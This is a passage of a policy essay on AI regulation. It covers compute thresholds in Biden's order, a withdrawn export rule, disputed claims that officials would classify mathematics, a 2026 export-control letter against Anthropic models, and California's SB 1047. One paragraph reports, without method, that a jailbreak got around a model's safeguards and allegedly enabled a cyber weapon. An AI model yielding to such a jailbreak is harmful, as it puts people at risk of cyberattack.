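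Many exporters would never have had to apply for a licence. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could have used an exception to send weights almost anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo. Open-weight models and weaker closed models were exempt. The rule would have most burdened companies from outside the United States and those allied countries that trained a large model in an American data centre and wanted to take the weights home.

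This rule set a threshold above which exporting a finished model could require a permit, and it did not restrict domestic training. It comes closer to the slogan than anything in section 4.2, because weights are numbers and some companies would have needed the government's permission to send them abroad. The encryption controls were similar, but they restricted online publication, which the 2025 rule exempted. The rule would therefore not have stopped a scholar in Bernstein's position from publishing. A developer needed no licence if it published its weights for everyone, but might have needed one to export weights it kept secret.

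Nobody had to comply with the part on weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the department said it was withdrawing the whole rule and had told its enforcement staff to ignore it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticises the rule for burdening companies and offending the dozens of countries it had placed in a second tier. The announcement also promises a regulation to complete the withdrawal and, later, a replacement. The formal repeal was slow to follow, and in June 2026 the government's online code of regulations still included the exception for companies from allied countries, under the heading *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* (eCFR).

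### Objections to the reporting duty

Critics could fairly say that the order picked out a technology by its size, regardless of its use. The definition of a dual-use foundation model does mention dangerous abilities, but the provisional thresholds applied to "any model" above them. The proposed rule likewise would have required notice of any training run above 10^26, even if the model was obviously harmless. A company training an enormous model to forecast the weather would have had to send the same notice as one training a model to write code. A dangerous model just below the threshold would not have required notice. The biological threshold reflected a model's purpose to some extent, but only through its training data.

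This objection describes the text correctly. The order would have collected some pointless reports and missed some useful ones, but that is a minor flaw when the only consequence is a report. The government would have used size to decide whom to question, and several of its questions were about what the model could do. The weather company would have spent some weeks on paperwork.

The choice of statute is harder to defend. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the order an unprecedented use of the Defense Production Act to regulate the commercial AI market. The Commerce Department had long used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence, so sending AI companies a questionnaire was not unusual in itself. But most of those surveys helped the government judge whether industry could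 supply what the armed forces needed. Biden's order sought information on whether a product might deceive its operators or copy itself, and the department had to recast those questions as matters of military supply. The order was revoked before any court had to decide whether the statute authorized such questions.

Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to regularly update the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. It set no minimum for the thresholds and did not specify whether they should rise or fall. A later Secretary of Commerce could have lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 operations and required many more companies to report, without a vote in Congress. The requirement that a model have tens of billions of parameters should have protected the smallest developers, but they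 could not have relied on it, because the provisional thresholds and the proposed rule both covered any model above the compute threshold.

The same power would also have let the department raise the threshold as computing got cheaper, without the kind of delay that had held up Apple in 1999. The department's 2024 proposal suggested that future updates might limit how many companies were covered, but that forecast was not binding. More important, section 4.2 let the department change only who had to report, so changing the threshold could not turn the duty to report into a duty to get permission.

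Critics who expected the reporting duty to become a permit requirement had some evidence on their side. In October 2024 the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) asked the department for wider quarterly reporting, a confidential channel for employees to pass on information, and a registry of large collections of chips. These requests would have expanded the reporting system without adding a permit. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its proposal, it said the information would help ensure that models "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the proposal contained no such standards. In January 2025, within fifteen months of the order, the bureau introduced a licence requirement based on the same threshold, as any critic who had warned in 2023 that officials would reuse it for something stricter had predicted.

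The export rule, however, needed its own legal basis and never extended to training. Under the 1997 law on computer exports, a reporting rule could become a permit rule, because an objection from a single department was enough to turn an exporter's notice into a licence requirement. Section 4.2 and the proposed rule had no such step. The Commerce Department could ask a developer more questions, but it could not object to the answers and stop the run. To gain that power, it would have needed a new rule and probably a different statute, because section 705 covers only gathering information.

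## The claim that the White House would classify mathematics

*Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a podcast episode by two investors, was released on 16 July 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. The investors discussed the two candidates' technology policies and explained why they were supporting Donald Trump. They said White House officials had told them that the government once made whole areas of physics secret and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. That would be far more serious than demanding reports. Even a cap on training compute would not go that far, since it would leave everyone free to study and publish the mathematics.

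### Four versions of the story

According to Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, the investors had warned the White House that regulating AI as a technology, instead of regulating its applications, might eventually mean banning certain kinds of higher mathematics. Andreessen said of the reply, "This was verbatim". By his account, the officials said that the government had classified entire areas of physics in the nuclear era and that the research had vanished. They said they could do this again and would "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen said he could not tolerate the thought of linear algebra becoming a state secret.

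After the election, in November 2024, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the meetings had taken place that spring and were the most alarming he had ever attended. In Grabien's excerpt, *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he says that officials planned to let a small number of large companies build AI under complete government control, and told him not to bother with start-ups. The excerpt does not mention mathematics. *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True?* (2024), a post on the conservative blog Power Line, says its writer watched the podcast but could not tell whether Andreessen had heard this plan from an official, or from which one.

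A few weeks later Andreessen gave a fuller version to the journalist Bari Weiss, in an interview The Free Press published as *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said he had asked how the government could lock AI down when people everywhere were already learning the mathematics. By his account, the officials answered that the government had classified whole branches of physics during the Cold War, and that they would do the same to the mathematics underneath AI if they decided they needed to. He also told Weiss that officials wanted to wrap two or three big companies in a "government cocoon", but said he was paraphrasing that part.

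Horowitz gave his own account in February 2026, in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. He recalls arguing that AI is mathematics at its core, so a government that regulates models is either outlawing parts of mathematics or "saying you can't do enough math". The official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and mentioned the nuclear physics of the 1940s, some of which was still classified. Horowitz says he was stunned, and that he doesn't know which physics is still classified.

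The threat gets weaker from one version to the next. In the July version, the officials say they will classify any mathematics they dislike. In the version Andreessen gave Weiss, they say they would do it if they decided they had to. In Horowitz's version, a single official says only that the government can, which does not mean it plans to. There is also reason to doubt the word "verbatim", since the conversation was some months old and neither man has produced a recording or notes.

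Both men agree that the investors brought up mathematics first. Horowitz was using a version of the slogan as an argument, apparently expecting the official to see that nobody could regulate mathematics. The official replied that the government had done something like it before. That sounds like a retort about whether the government had the power, and it would be a strange way to announce a secret policy. It was still foolish to say this to two people who already suspected the administration of wanting to control their industry.

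### What other witnesses have said

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has denied hearing of any plan to allow only a few AI companies. He was well placed to hear of one, since OpenAI would almost certainly have been among the few, but he also had reason to deny it. His denial has no bearing on the separate remark about mathematics.

Nobody from the government's side seems to have publicly confirmed or denied that remark. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, discussed the administration's policy at length with the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025, but does not appear to have settled what anyone said about mathematics. The evidence for the remark is therefore the testimony of two business partners who shared an interest in the outcome and had ample opportunity to compare memories.

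They are probably right that an official said something of the kind. Horowitz's version is more believable because it is modest and includes his own leading question. The evidence that the administration intended to act on the remark is much weaker. The executive order set up no system for classifying research. Two weeks after the podcast, the Commerce Department agency that had run the consultation on published weights recommended monitoring the risks and advised against restricting those weights for now, which would be unlikely if the administration planned to classify the mathematics behind them.

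### Information that is born secret

The official had in mind a real precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data that Congress redefined in 1954. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it falls into the category without any official action, though officials can release it. If an engineer who has never held a government job or seen a secret document works out a new way to set off a hydrogen bomb, her notes legally count as Restricted Data from the moment she writes them.

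Ordinary classification is much narrower. The executive order that governs it lets an official classify information only if the official decides that it needs protection and the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

The government has tested the born-secret rule against a publisher only once. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a journalist with no security clearance who had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran the article that November. As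 with Bernstein's encryption code, the dispute ended before a higher court could decide whether the Constitution allowed the restriction.

### Did whole branches of physics stop?

The officials in Andreessen's account said that classified research vanished. Some of it did disappear from public view, at least for a while. Physicists in the United States began holding back papers on nuclear fission in 1940, at first voluntarily. In January 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their report on the discovery of plutonium, but it did not appear in print until 1946. After the war, the government kept secret weapon designs, uranium enrichment methods and, for some years, much of what it knew about reactors.

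Controlled fusion, the attempt to get useful energy from the reaction that powers the sun, is the example that best supports the investors. For most of the 1950s the American programme was secret. A young physicist outside it could not have read its results or joined the discussion, so to that extent the government really had closed off an entire field. But the research continued in government laboratories, and in 1958 the United States made it public at a conference in Geneva. Much of the work on laser fusion remained classified until the 1990s because it was so close to weapons design, but that work continued too.

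Most of nuclear physics was never secret in this way. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a long official account of the science behind the bomb. Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen published their models of how protons and neutrons are arranged in the nucleus in 1949, and later shared a Nobel Prize for them. Physicists worked out the modern theory of elementary particles in open journals in the 1960s and 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's suggestion that overclassification might explain why fundamental physics has made so little progress since Einstein and John von Neumann. His point that classification did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union is stronger, since the Soviets obtained the design through spies and tested a close copy in 1949.

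The mathematics of the bomb is an even closer comparison, and the government allowed much of it to be published. Stanislaw Ulam and von Neumann developed the Monte Carlo method at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, to follow neutrons through a bomb by simulating many random paths and averaging the results. Ulam and Nicholas Metropolis described the method in a statistics journal in 1949, and it later spread to finance, engineering and AI. The weapons programs that used the method, and the measurements fed into them, stayed secret.

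### Whether any law could reach linear algebra

The Atomic Energy Act does not apply to someone who multiplies two matrices to train a chatbot, because doing so does not create data about nuclear weapons, nuclear material or nuclear power. Multiplying matrices that describe the inside of a warhead may well produce a secret result, but it does not make the method of multiplication secret.

Governments have kept other mathematics secret by controlling the people who produced it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found what was essentially the RSA encryption algorithm. GCHQ kept his discovery secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT found the same method independently and announced it in 1977. An American agency could similarly classify AI research that it carried out or paid for, but it could not control a professor working on the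 same problem with her own funds.

A third law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, does apply to private individuals, but only when they seek a patent. The government can then order them not to disclose the invention. In 1978 it issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had devised an encryption device, but withdrew it after protests. Nobody can patent linear algebra, so nobody would file an application that could lead to such an order.

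Export law is broader, but it also has exceptions for public knowledge. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on a later dispute, notes that the export regulations do not apply to software that is already widely disseminated. It adds that the emergency powers act that underlies American sanctions and Biden's cloud provisions bars controls on "informational materials". The essay says both exceptions reflect First Amendment values.

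No existing law would have let the White House classify linear algebra. Congress could try to write a born-secret law for AI, but any court reviewing it would start from the rules against prior restraint, which the *Bernstein* panel thought would cover mathematical equations. A law aimed at unpublished training methods would be more plausible than one aimed at matrices, because a new method can be dangerous and can still be kept secret. But it would change less than it might seem to, since the leading AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

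If an official did threaten to classify mathematics, he was claiming a power that the government did not have and that the executive order did not give it. A compute threshold would not have helped him either, because secrecy law depends on what information reveals, and a page of equations can reveal a great deal without any computation.

### The story returns in March 2026

By early 2026 the Trump administration was fighting with Anthropic, which wanted to limit how the military used its models. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X to an old clip of Andreessen talking to Weiss. He wrote "True", and then pointed out that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic.

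According to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI czar Sacks blasts Biden ties* (2026), the post drew nearly 60 million views in a day. The article focuses on the claim about two or three protected companies and does not mention mathematics. It presents the "government cocoon" line as the officials' own words and omits Andreessen's warning that he was paraphrasing. Sacks had not been part of the Biden administration, and his "True" added no evidence about the meetings. But it put the Trump administration on record against the government choosing which AI companies may operate, three months before Trump signed his own AI order.

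### A classified threshold with no compute in it

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it mainly as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* describes it as a reversal by an administration that took office promising to leave AI alone, and attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws.

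The full text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains a threshold based on capability. Section 3 directs several agencies to develop a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order contains no figure for training compute, cluster speed or number of parameters, and it does not direct officials to choose one.

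The agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework around it. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development met the definition. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing AI models.

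The government had now made part of AI policy secret, which resembled the 2024 story, but the secret part was its own test. This creates a practical problem for developers, because a company can estimate its training compute in advance but can't calculate its score on a test it hasn't seen. The order partly addresses this by letting companies ask early and by telling officials to share results where appropriate.

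Section 3(c) only prevents anyone from reading a licensing power into section 3. It does not forbid agencies to require licences under other laws, and section 5 states that the order does not impair any authority an agency already has. As Transformer noted, the order also does not explain what would happen if the tests found a model too dangerous to release.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards for ordinary customers. The government answered that question ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone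 within hours. He calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company without first going through public rule-making. The Harvard Law Review essay reports that the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries and a provision on emerging technology in the 2018 export-control statute. The letter named the two Claude models and set no general standard that other developers could apply to their own models.

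Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, gave the administration's side. In Rozenshtein's summary, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Sacks claimed the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. When Anthropic refused, the government turned to export controls as a last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites a similar account from an unnamed official, who said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

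Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, that the government had known about them before the release, and that other public models could find them too. The company's quarrel with the Pentagon made the government's motives harder to judge. Pete Hegseth, who ran the Pentagon, celebrated the restriction as proof that he had been right to expel the company.

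The two sides argued about what the models could do and how well the safeguards worked. Neither side's account mentions how many operations it took to train the models.

The legal basis was doubtful. Export rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but they leave out object code, the form a computer runs. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its code or weights, so the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat each exchange as a release of the technology. The government could reply that a rival might copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of answers and training on them, which Anthropic had accused Chinese laboratories of doing. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the model and its output were informational materials.

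The control on foreign employees came closer to restricting research, and it recalls Peter Junger's worry about his foreign students. Rozenshtein points out that the letter could have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Neither the reporting duty nor the compute thresholds in Biden's order had kept scientists from accessing their own companies' models.

### Licensing in practice

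Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, compares the affair to an imaginary country with no drug regulator. Dean Ball had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House the year before, so he was not a natural defender of Biden's approach. The country's officials boast that they will never license drugs, then offer companies a voluntary safety review. One company skips the review and releases a drug, a few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country has gone from almost no regulation to a system that nearly every expert considers far too strict.

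The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and it may not have existed when the company released Fable. Ball's main complaint still holds. He writes that there was "no actual policy to criticize", only two hostile parties with different stories. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, the original posting of the essay, quotes section 3(c) in full. That section forbids reading the order as a licensing scheme, which looks very strange beside the letter, because a company that needs the government's consent to offer its product is subject to licensing in practice, even if no law uses the word.

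Four members of Congress, two from each party, pressed the same point. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks which standards and "evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain permission. Legislators would not have needed to ask most of these questions if the government had been applying any published threshold. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

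The department began easing the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

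Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) argues that even after the controls ended, the United States was still running "essentially a licensing regime" for the most advanced models. The government also restricted access to a new model from OpenAI. A developer planning a release that summer would have been reckless not to ask Washington first, regardless of section 3(c). The administration could answer that it had used an emergency power against a specific danger and given it up within three weeks. That is a reasonable defence of the decision about Fable, but the next developer still cannot know when the government will use the power again.

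Andreessen and Horowitz said less about this than their earlier statements would suggest. Transformer cites Andreessen's earlier warning that AI regulation would "impose tyranny" beyond anything the Communists and Fascists had imagined. Neither man appears to have described Trump's order or the June letter as an attack on mathematics, although the letter restricted people's use of AI far more than Biden's questionnaire had.

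### Where the restriction came from

The government could have used the compute threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's abandoned export rule. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* notes that the bureau was not enforcing that rule's entry for model weights in June 2026. The letter relied on other powers instead. Biden's separate reporting threshold had ended almost 17 months earlier.

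Critics who had predicted that officials would stretch whatever powers they had could reasonably feel vindicated. But any who expected a reporting threshold to become a permit requirement were wrong about the mechanism. Commerce required permits for two finished models because of what it believed they could do. It did not need to count operations to identify them, so repealing every compute threshold in American law would not have prevented the letter.

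The June restriction also left Anthropic free to train a larger model and publish any mathematics, since it controlled only who could use two products. A published compute threshold might have been a poor guide to which models were dangerous, but Anthropic could have known in advance whether it applied.

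## California's SB 1047: duties before training and before release

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill used the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, but while the order required developers to report on their models, SB 1047 would have required them to take precautions before training a model and again before releasing it. The first version would have barred them from starting training if the risk looked too great. Legislators rewrote the bill several times before it reached Governor Gavin Newsom. The slogan about banning mathematics fits the first version better than the last, and some of the public argument concerned wording that legislators later removed.

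### The February version

The bill began as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It defined a covered model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train "in 2024" or that performed about as well as such a model on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare leading models. A model that fell short on one benchmark still counted if its general capability was similar. The bill set no minimum training cost.

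Over time, the performance test could have covered much cheaper models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If the number needed halved every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 3 × 10^24 in 2029. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $4 million instead of $140 million. A small company could then have trained a covered model using far less compute than the threshold. The campaign for the bill wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that covered models would cost more than $100 million to train. That was a fair description of the first covered models, but the bill's text did not include that condition.

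The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, explains that the words "in 2024" were left over from drafting and that Wiener had agreed to delete them. Deleting them would have made the comparison vaguer, because a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2029 would probably perform far better than one from 2024. Developers would not have known which to compare their own models with.

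Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, even after someone modified it. A capability was hazardous if it would make any of these harms much easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
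- $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of similar severity.

A developer that could exclude all of these would file a certificate under penalty of perjury with a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and could then start training. If a model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than one that already had a positive determination, its developer could instead make the determination on that basis. This would have helped the small company of 2029, although it would still have had to file the certificate.

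A developer that could not rule out the danger had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and follow the Division's guidance and industry best practices. It also had to write a detailed safety plan, put senior staff in charge of it, and give the Division a copy. It had to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms.

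After training, the developer had to test the model. If the developer still could not rule out a hazardous capability, it had to add safeguards before release and set requirements for anyone who built on the model. It also could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

### How close the first version came to a ban

The duty to refrain from training does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of threshold. It was not a cap, because a developer could have trained a model of any size that it reasonably thought safe. It was not a permit threshold, because no official had to approve the run. But a developer that had met every other requirement could still have been forbidden to train, and no official could have lifted the prohibition. A critic would therefore have been right to say that the February bill banned some computation in advance.

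The bill also gave the Division indirect influence over training. Developers that could not certify their models as safe had to follow its guidance, and their safety plans had to meet any further criteria it set. The Division could have used these powers to make training very difficult without refusing a permit.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which described a "perpetual catch-22" in a later version of the bill. The Chamber argued that developers had to train a model to find out whether it was dangerous, but could not train it until they knew. In fact, developers that could not make the determination could still train the model if they carried out the other duties. The Chamber did have a point about timing, because the determination required developers to judge the dangers of a model that did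 not exist yet. The committee also found this confusing and removed the self-certification in June.

The committee also thought the word "refrain" was weak. It cited a dictionary definition and concluded that the bill's rule on release arguably only required developers to try not to release a dangerous model. The same doubt would apply to the matching rule on training.

### The version sent to the governor

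Legislators passed a considerably different bill in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | February 2024 | Sent to the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP for more than $10 million |
| Before training | Certify that the model will not be hazardous, or adopt security, shutdown and safety plans; do not start if an unreasonable risk remains | Adopt security, shutdown and safety plans, and publish the safety plan with secrets removed |
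| Before release | Test the model and add safeguards; do not release it if an unreasonable risk remains | Test the model, keep the results and add safeguards; do not use or release it if there is an unreasonable risk |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labour, then up to 30%; perjury for false certificates | Up to 10% of the cost of computing, then up to 30%, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat; no perjury clause |
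| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |

In both versions, only the state's Attorney General could sue for these penalties. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* quotes Ari Kagan, a consultant working with Wiener, who expected the Attorney General's office to pursue only extraordinarily important cases because it had few staff to spare.

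The final bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Like the first version, from February, it gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, but the reports now went to the Attorney General. It required an annual statement, signed by a senior executive, for every covered model in use, while the first version had required one only from developers that could not certify their models as safe. Both versions required companies that ran large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough power to train a covered model and ask what they intended to do with it.

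The cost floor was the most important change to the bill's reach. If a run of 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, a developer would pass the $100 million floor first and become subject to the bill on reaching 10^26. If prices fell below about $1.44 per chip-hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would not cover the model. The floor therefore excluded developers that spent less than $100 million, however far the price of computing fell.

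The investment firm a16z, founded by Andreessen and Horowitz, was not reassured. *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), its letter to Wiener dated 2 August, objects that many AI start-ups raise more than $100 million and that rapid progress would soon bring large numbers of them under the bill. But a company that can spend $100 million on computing for a single model isn't small, even if it is young. The letter also compares the threshold to the export limits of the 1990s, which today's smartphones would exceed. Those limits had no cost floor, however, and a cost floor would have exempted Apple's G4.

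From 2027, the Government Operations Agency was to update the compute thresholds every year, with the board's approval. The bill limited this power, contrary to the firm's complaint that it had no guardrails. The agency had to consider federal thresholds, outside comments and the computing power used by models known to be dangerous, and it could not change the $100 million cost floor, which would rise with inflation. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the compute threshold below that would have covered no additional models. The Assembly committee pointed out that if models costing less than $100 million turned out to be dangerous, only the legislature could extend the law to them.

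The bill also had to settle who was responsible for a model that another company had altered. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the original developer would have kept its responsibilities, which the committee doubted it could fulfil. OpenAI had told customers that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour, whereas GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on 13 trillion tokens. The original developer would have had to guard against changes made with up to almost a third of the compute that defined a covered model, even though a tiny fraction might be enough to make a safe model dangerous.

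### What the final bill forbade

The final bill no longer required developers to refrain from training, but it prohibited them from using a covered model, or making it available to others, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms were much the same disasters as in the February version, except that the bill now excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

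Unlike a cap on training compute, SB 1047 would have let a developer train a model with 10^28 operations and sell it, provided that the model posed no unreasonable risk. The developer could not have sold a model that did pose such a risk, but could still have finished training and studying it, because the prohibition exempted training and reasonable evaluation. The number of operations would have determined which developers had to assess their models' risk, but not whether that risk was unreasonable.

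Training still carried some legal risk. The safety plan had to set out how the developer would meet its duty to take reasonable care to avoid "producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company that began a run without such a plan would have broken the law, and the Attorney General could have sought a court order against it. The threshold still triggered duties rather than banning training, because a developer that took the required precautions could always complete its run.

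### Two developers under the final bill

Suppose a start-up spends $1 million fine-tuning an open model, whose weights anyone can download. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^23 operations. The original model would not have been covered in 2024 either, since no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations. But assume the original took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $280 million, so that it was covered.

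The start-up has used about a fortieth of the operations and spent a tenth of the money needed to count as a developer under the bill, so it needs no safety plan, auditor or statement and may sell its version. The August letter claimed that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law, but the duties applied only to developers. The firm behind the letter was right that the text at the time set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Legislators later added the $10 million minimum.

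The duties of the company that trained the original model are less clear. The bill required its safety plan to describe how it tests for the risks of later modifications, including cheap fine-tuning. It also made the company responsible for "covered model derivatives", but a fine-tuned copy counted as one only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this seems to exclude the start-up's version. That may have been a drafting mistake, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

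Suppose a large company spends $200 million on computing for a new model. That buys 100 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the model exceeds both the compute threshold and the cost floor. Before training begins, the company must secure its systems, make sure it can shut the model down, write a safety plan, publish an edited copy and send that copy to the Attorney General. It does not have to wait for a reply or get the plan approved.

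If tests on the finished model show no serious danger, the company adds appropriate safeguards, releases the model, and within 30 days sends the Attorney General its statement on the model's risks. But if the tests show that the model gives novices real help in making a nerve agent, and that the safeguards are easy to get around, the company may not sell the model or use it to write its own software. It may keep testing and retraining the model until the risk is no longer unreasonable. If it releases the model anyway and someone dies as a result, it faces damages and a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one.

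### Prison for developers

Under the early version of SB 1047, developers could face prison only for perjury, which requires a deliberate lie. A letter organised by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. This was false under every version of the bill. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, explained that honest mistakes and wrong predictions about a model are not perjury.

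Other opponents were more careful. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) warned of possible imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities, and a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* describes the penalty in similar terms. Both were roughly right about the early text, if the misrepresentation was deliberate. a16z's August letter added the reasonable practical objection that executives would have had to swear to estimates of how bad an uncertain harm might be, and might have feared prosecution for leaving out a harm. Lawyers would then have told them to list every conceivable risk, which would have made the documents less useful.

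Legislators removed the perjury clause that month. The bill that Newsom received created no crimes, though developers could lose a great deal of money under it.

### A kill switch in downloaded models

The February version required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model, defined as stopping all copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The wording did not make clear whether this meant only the developer, in which case the requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. If it meant anyone, the developer would have needed a way to switch off those copies too. The requirement was popularly called a "kill switch", a term used in the Senate Judiciary Committee's own analysis as well as by opponents.

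Wiener said he never meant to include copies outside the developer's control. Consistent with this, the final text limited the shutdown requirement to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) correctly describes the duty as applying to models that companies directly control. Someone running a downloaded model on their own computer would not have been affected, but a customer renting a very large cluster might have been, because the cluster's operator would have had to be able to cut off the machines.

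### The end of open models

Neither version of the bill banned open models, and in 2024 no open model was large enough to be covered. The serious objection concerned future open models that would be large enough. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren of California argued that small companies depend on models that bigger companies release for free. She wrote that if the law made the original developer liable for what others did with a model, the natural response would be to stop releasing open models.

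Wiener answered that people could already sue a developer whose model contributed to harm, and that his bill created a much narrower liability. He overstated how narrow it was when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. The bill also allowed action over an imminent threat, and the final version let the Attorney General seek a court order for any violation. But he was right that developers of open models had never been immune from lawsuits.

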